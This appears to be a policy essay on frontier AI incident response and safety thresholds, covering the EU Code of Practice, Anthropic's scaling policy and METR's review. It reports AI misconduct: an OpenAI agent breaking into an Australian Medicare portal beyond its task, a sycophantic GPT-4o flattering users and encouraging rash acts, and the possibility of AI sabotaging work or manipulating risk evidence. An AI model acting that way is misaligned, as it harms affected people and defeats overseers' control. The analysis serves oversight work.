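A company does not have to try these in order. Monitoring, for example, suits a problem that staff can catch before it does much harm. After its models misbehaved on outside testers' systems, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

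Limits on use can block far more than they need to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, about two months after launching the model, Anthropic changed its biology filters so that they blocked about 85% less. Anthropic wanted to reduce false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filters blocked. The filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

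Delaying a release leaves the risks of internal use in place. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Even if customers cannot use such a model, thieves could still steal it, and it could still sabotage the company's own work. Pausing training leaves similar risks, because the company still has the weights it has already trained. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies must keep protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

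Whether to close one channel or suspend the whole model depends on what the company knows about the fault. Suppose a successful attack with Model K would do $1 trillion of damage, so that each day without filters adds an average of about $1.2 million in expected damage. If closing the faulty channel costs the company and its customers $300,000 a day and suspending the model costs them $20 million a day, closing the channel is worthwhile and suspension is not. But if the attack would do $20 trillion of damage, the expected loss is about $23 million a day, and suspension is worthwhile if nobody can locate the fault. The company's accounts would show the lost sales but not the expected damage, most of which would fall on other people, which is a good reason to write the rule before anyone has to apply it.

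### Measure 4.2 of the EU Code

Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must do three things:

1. Keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". A restriction can be a change to the licence or the rules of use.
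2. Add safeguards against misuse or theft.
3. Identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new decision on whether they are acceptable.

Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do both by switching it off. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so for an open model it has to make the decision before release.

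The duty to act on foreseeable problems is the most demanding part. If the success rate of attacks on Model K's filters rises from 1% to 3% to 5% over three months, the company must act before the rate breaches the limit. But Measure 4.2 has no deadline for restricting a model, and the company decides what is necessary. It could spend weeks determining whether the risk is still acceptable while customers keep using the model. An internal procedure with automatic limits would fill this gap.

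The European Commission can also intervene, as its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The reporting deadlines of Measure 9.3

The Code is much more precise about reporting. A company whose model was directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the type of harm.

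| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a data breach, so the deadlines do not follow how serious the harm is. Presumably the authorities need to hear soonest about damage that may still be spreading.

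The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a company learns on 3 March that its model helped someone destroy equipment at a power station, it must report by 5 March and send the first update by 2 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June. The company must keep the records for at least five years.

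A company must report a harm when a link between the model and the harm is reasonably likely, even if it has not been proven. To encourage reporting, the Code's preamble states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The deadlines in Measure 9.3 run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. The measure doesn't require companies to report to anyone except the authorities, so the owner of a hacked computer system, who may need the information most urgently, has no right to it under this measure.

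### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. It launched the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns.

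The trial results were less independent of the fault than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, on which a model that has learned to please people will score well.

The update reached all its intended users on 25 April. OpenAI watched their reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback finished after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

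The rollback went well because OpenAI was watching for trouble and had an earlier version to return to. The failure was the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI's account says only that "we" made that decision, so outsiders do not know who heard the doubts or who overruled them. Under a rule like the one for validators' objections at Model K's company, a named executive would have had to answer the testers in writing before the launch could go ahead. A few days spent investigating what felt off might have been enough to find the problem, since flattery is easy to test for once someone thinks of it. A slower rollout would also have helped. If OpenAI had given the update to 5% of users for the first weekend, it would have reached at most about 25 million people.

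OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic acted on weaker evidence a month later. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its stronger ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Its policy left such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

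Anthropic had prepared the protections in advance, so they were in place from the first day of the release. It credits its policy with pushing it to develop the filters. Nine months later, it still did not know whether the model had needed the protections. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have gone without the stronger protections for those nine months.

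Anthropic handled one part of the episode less carefully. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders or any employee working under a state's control. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for getting around the filters than from theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. Both arguments are reasonable, but when a company relaxes a requirement days before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether its reasons are good or bad. A better procedure would have frozen the standard once the release was in preparation, or required validators to approve the change.

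### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The public got a filtered model, Fable 5, two months later.

No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this restriction, because the policy has none for hacking. GovAI notes that the February 2026 version dropped its references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. Anthropic therefore relied on its own judgment. It restricted the model before any public access, so it had nothing to withdraw.

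Restricting access from the start is safer than restricting it later, and it also produces evidence from real use. The Code's examples of safeguards include expanding access gradually, based on monitoring after release. But selected users may be more careful than the public, so their good behaviour shows little about what attackers would do. A written threshold for hacking would have let outsiders predict the restriction and check whether Anthropic applied the same standard to its next model. A developer should also decide at the start what conditions must be met before it widens access, such as a certain number of failed attacks on the new filters. Otherwise, commercial pressure to admit more users will grow every month, and the developer will have no fixed test to help it resist.

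### Eleven months without biological filters

The filters that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' platforms until April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both logging and the blocking of dangerous content, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* on the Russian technology site iXBT. With both off, Anthropic could have mistaken a lack of alerts from these platforms for a lack of dangerous requests.

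The gap lasted about eleven months. Anthropic found it in April 2026 and disclosed it about four months later, in its risk report of 14 August. The company had published its previous risk report in February, while the filters were still off, and in August it downgraded that report's verdict (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

At Model K's company, a complete failure of the filters would use up the safety margin in nine days. Anthropic's gap was narrower because it affected contractors rather than the general public, and the company or its suppliers presumably knew who most of them were. But nobody had decided to trust these contractors without filters, and 50,000 people is a large group to trust in that way.

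A daily test request through every channel would probably have found the gap within about a day. Two design rules would also have helped. No single setting should turn off both a safeguard and its logs, and every exemption from a filter should expire after, say, 30 days unless a named person renews it.

The delay in disclosure was consistent with Anthropic's policy. The company generally waits until its next risk report, which can be up to six months away, to disclose departures from the safeguards it has described. If it confirms a policy breach reported by a staff member and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public. The policy sets a 30-day limit for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model. The same limit would suit broken safeguards, since by then the company should have fixed them and disclosure would no longer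 help an attacker.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. Other developers may have similar gaps that they have not found or not disclosed. If Anthropic suffers more for disclosing its mistakes than they do for staying silent, they will have little reason to follow its example, so all developers should have a duty to disclose.

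### The Medicare portal breach, June 2026

The last of these cases involved an AI agent inside OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI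 found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach at the time. The company's security team found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials were told nine days after the email.

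| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

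The 54 days matter most, because during that time nobody could repair the portal or restrain the agent. The best opportunity to stop the agent came earlier, when its attempt on the health institute failed. If that failure had triggered an alert and an automatic stop, the agent would never have reached the Medicare portal, which is why near misses are useful triggers. An agent without the usual safeguards also needs tighter limits on internet access than a public model, and this one evidently had enough access to attack a government.

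The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. If the breach had counted as a serious incident under the EU Code, the company would have had to report it by 17 August, but only to European officials, who had no control over the portal. A developer's own procedure should therefore require it to tell the owner of an affected system directly, for example within 72 hours, even if the investigation is unfinished. The published timeline identifies the team that recorded the breach but not the person who decided when to tell Australia.

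Australia's procedure accounts for the last nine days, but OpenAI could have shortened them by contacting the national cybersecurity authorities as well. Notification is not complete until someone acknowledges it. If nobody replies within a day, the sender should telephone, and then try someone more senior.

### The promise to pause

The cases above each concern a single model or fault. A developer may also find that its models are becoming dangerous faster than it can put safeguards in place, in which case the relevant response is to pause development. In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next capability level.

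The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the October 2024 version was much broader. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate.

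Before the February 2026 version of its policy (version 3), Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises to keep roughly its existing protections, and to add the strongest ones only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but protection against theft by the most capable states, which the old policy would eventually have required, became a recommendation to the whole industry.

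Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer who pauses alone lets careless ones take the lead. It gives three others. It had hoped governments would take notice when a model crossed a threshold, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so regulation was not going to hold every developer to the same standard. Finally, a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher standards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

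GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could halt its business. Any escalation procedure with severe consequences carries this danger. Staff at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had a similar reason to prefer the risk model that gave the lower figure.

Of these arguments, only the one about competitors directly supports dropping the pause, and it depends on how close they are and whether they would also stop if the leader did. Ambiguous tests are a reason to change the trigger, and Anthropic showed in May 2025 that it could act when a danger was merely possible. A company would have less incentive to deny that a model had crossed the threshold if outside reviewers made that decision. To the argument that no company can meet the standards, critics can reply that the promise provided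 for a pause in exactly that case.

GovAI's researchers at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the promise, releasing such a model would have done more harm to the company's reputation. An actual pause would also have shown governments, more credibly than any report, that the company thought the danger was serious. GovAI also worries that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and thinks Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work.

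Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some of them now trust its other commitments less. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but it can do so at any time, including when the policy becomes burdensome. The policy was therefore a statement of intent, and employees or investors who relied on it as a guarantee had less protection than they thought.

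GovAI compared three options for Anthropic: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception, and openly dropping the promise while publishing more about the risks. On balance, it came to prefer the last, which is the new policy, because it doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought an honest statement was better than a promise the company would not keep. This argument is persuasive about honesty, but disclosing a risk does not reduce it. GovAI is also unsure whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining modest, unconditional commitments.

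Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay development in certain cases that depend on its competitors' position and safeguards, but only for models that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that could be matched at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other circumstances. Because Anthropic signed the EU Code, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable under criteria it writes itself, whatever its competitors do.

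In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although its policy no longer committed it to pause. A company can evidently do this without a prior commitment, but it can also end a voluntary pause at any time.

Under competitive pressure, developers might be more likely to keep a smaller promise than the original one. A developer could commit to delaying any release for 30 days if a required safeguard is not ready, and to publishing the reason. It would then go ahead only if its board voted to do so and outside reviewers had commented. A company would rarely lose its place among the leaders over a month's delay, so it would have less reason to abandon the promise or deny that a model had crossed a threshold. The delay would give governments and other developers a month's warning, but it would not contain a danger that takes years to solve.

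## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds went through the whole procedure in 2026. The company assessed its models against it in two risk reports, METR reviewed both assessments, and in November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. The threshold addresses the danger that AI takes over so much of AI research that models improve faster than people can understand them or build safeguards. Anthropic's policy also mentions energy, robotics and weapons, where very fast research could threaten international security. For now the company tests only for AI research, because its models are probably strongest there, progress is easier to assess, and faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers in the policy.

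### The wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, contains two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The replacement test is met if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The acceleration test has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
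- The rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

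The company has to find a doubling, but it only has to judge automation a plausible cause. A forecast counts as much as a measurement. Comparing with the fastest past pace keeps the company from mistaking the end of a slow period for a speed-up.

Anthropic also reworded its threshold for AI research between its February and August risk reports, and it lists the update among its policy changes. It therefore did not judge the two reports by quite the same rule.

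### What counts as double

The policy explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain. Because such gains multiply, two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81. A developer that progresses twice as fast therefore makes an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. If *G* is the gain in a year, the speed-up is

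ln *G* / ln 9

An 18-fold gain is a speed-up of only about 1.3, and a 27-fold gain is one of 1.5.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. If algorithms then improve 1.8 times as fast while computing power still triples each year, the yearly gain is 3 × 3^1.8, or about 22-fold, which is 1.4 times the usual rate of progress. Even this estimate is generous, because many experiments have to wait for free computers however quickly researchers write the code.

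METR's Thomas Kwa makes a similar point in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. He argues that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. One reader replied that when code is easy to produce, a team can try more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

### The February report and METR's first review

The February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

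In its May 2026 review, METR found that the survey was little help in judging the level of risk because too few people had answered and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

METR's more serious objection was to the structure of the argument. It said Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before then. Even if a company is right that its models cannot replace its researchers, its research could still be moving much faster than it can handle.

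METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the February evidence alone. It eventually agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, namely its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any field. The lack of reports is weak support, since a company that automated its research might not announce it. But METR was right to judge the argument separately from the conclusion, because Anthropic needed a sound argument for the next model, when later evidence might be less favourable.

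METR advised Anthropic to run larger and more detailed surveys and to report other evidence that could serve as leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the effects show up in finished models. Anthropic referred to leading indicators in its August report, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

### The public and private versions of the August report

By August, AI was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, according to the trading platform Webull. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and concluded that its models had not met the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds "noticeably less conviction" than in February. Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored so well that further improvement no longer showed. These tests were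 therefore becoming less useful just as it was becoming less clear whether the models had met the threshold, and Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of its own speed.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, this would produce a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold for a speed-up of 2.

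The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but also with a speed-up of 1.2. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons to keep the underlying figures private. It could still have said that the estimate was close to the threshold and might be above it, which would have revealed very little to competitors.

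There is some support for Anthropic's verdict, though not for its wording. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers. Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

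METR published its review on 5 November, 83 days after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because the risk rating covered the damage the July models could do, while the threshold is meant to warn that much more capable models may arrive soon.

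### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of its own, larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

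Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR also saw forecasts for a future model. This was more information than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

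For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, to place it on the same timeline as the public models.

The unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. An outsider who watches only product launches could not have seen this evidence.

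The table shows METR's estimates beside the one from Anthropic's private report. The last column applies each speed-up to the policy's example, in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Yearly gain in the policy's example |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
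| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Threshold | 2 | 81-fold |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

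METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Anthropic may also have had a relatively slow period before late 2025.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This judgment also drew on evidence that METR could not publish. Even if it is right, it may not apply to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers.

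### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The policy's attribution condition was even harder to assess. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by its subjective estimate.

Researchers gave different accounts in the interviews. One said some experiments had once not seemed worth a day or two of coding, but staff now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold on average, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the estimates were roughly right, the gap between 12 and 2 would show how little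 of a gain in personal productivity reaches the finished models.

METR's estimate of 80% easily satisfies the condition that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. But it makes another condition harder to meet. The policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and that may not be the old pace. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then be 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 times the old one, and the speed-up relative to that is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the share stayed at 80%, the overall speed-up *s* would have to satisfy

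*s* / (1 + 0.2 × (*s* − 1)) ≥ 2

which gives *s* of at least about 2.7.

On this reading, METR's central estimate falls well short of the threshold. Other people read the policy more simply. After reading the policy and her colleagues' report on their investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz). Readers could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, because the policy does not specify how to calculate the pace without AI.

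### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but not why. The forecasts for future models are also missing.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is stronger here than it would be for most redactions, because if fast AI research is the danger, a public account of how to speed it up would make the danger worse. But the same reason would justify hiding the evidence in the cases where the public most needs it.

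METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled the question. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let Congress examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

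### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, which it revised twice in about two weeks. Zinner compares the versions:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
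| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. The two statements are consistent because the card covers one model, while the acceleration test covers the company's overall rate of progress.

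A company has good reason to act on a forecast. Benchmark results come only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will decide too late. If research moved at double speed, the 118 days between 15 July and 10 November would bring as much progress as almost eight months at the old pace.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check an unpublished forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its decision may have been right and well reasoned, but readers can see only the conclusion.

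A prospectus is also an unusual place to announce a safety decision. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in one, which gives them a reason to disclose risks promptly. They also want to impress investors, and a claim that AI is speeding up their research does that. In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) notes that the disclosure advertised Anthropic's technical lead while warning that safety constraints could slow its business. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Employees and researchers who followed only those pages would have missed the disclosure.

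### What the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Crossing this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training, restrict a model or delay a release. Under version 3.4, its plan has five parts:

1. Carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
2. Reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles.
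3. Assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings and by testing whether its own auditing methods can be fooled.
4. Make its internal testers better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together.
5. Publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party.

The plan has no deadlines. According to GovAI, the equivalent commitment in the February version of the policy was to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

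Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. At this threshold, it says a developer should make a strong argument that not even users backed by the most powerful states could cause a catastrophe with the developer's models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic warns that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. That possibility is a weakness of its own plan to have AI search the logs, and a reason for people to check samples of the logs by hand.

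A full external review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed this threshold. But in November Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it had not yet finished, just after writing that its newest model fell short. Read literally, the rule might not apply to any existing model. The fifth part of the plan calls for outside review anyway, and Anthropic should confirm that it considers this binding. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one.

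On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. In the filing of 10 November, it wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. On 30 November it paused general releases, its largest step since the declaration, which went beyond what the threshold requires. It had not made the policy change by 2 December.

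### How well the validation worked

METR's work most clearly affected what the public knew. Without it, readers would have seen Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" but not the private estimate of 1.97. METR also showed that the survey in the February report was weak, and it went beyond checking Anthropic's argument by producing an independent measurement.

It is less clear whether METR changed Anthropic's decision. The declaration came five days after METR's review, but Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold. By then METR had finished 11 weeks of work at the company, and its questions may have influenced the staff who made the estimate. The staff may equally have reached it from Anthropic's own data alone.

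METR's review of the August report came too late to affect decisions about the July models. Anthropic released two more pairs of models between July and mid-November. If research keeps getting faster, a review that takes 83 days will cover less and less of what matters. METR had continuous access during its stay, so it could have reported a short finding in September, such as "the August estimate is close to two", and published the full analysis later.

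The criterion was only partly measurable. A rate of progress can be estimated, and the footnote with the 81-fold example makes the meaning of "double" unusually precise. But Anthropic did not specify which index to use, which period counts as the baseline or how to subtract AI's contribution. Even within a single index, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on an assumption about task difficulty. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

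A single cut-off at two is poorly suited to such uncertain data. METR's estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With an interval of the same proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 for the company to be confident that it had crossed the threshold, and fall below about 1.4 for it to be confident that it had not. Between those values, the company would have to rely on judgment.

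The Basel backtest handles the same difficulty with a yellow zone, in which a bank faces a higher capital requirement unless it can explain its results. Anthropic could similarly name one index and one baseline period, and treat the threshold as met whenever the upper end of the interval is above two, unless outside reviewers agree that it has not been met. Under that rule, the private estimate of 1.97 would have counted as a crossing in August. The rule would cause some false alarms, but these would mainly require Anthropic to keep better logs, do more security research and get an outside review, all of which it should probably want to do anyway.

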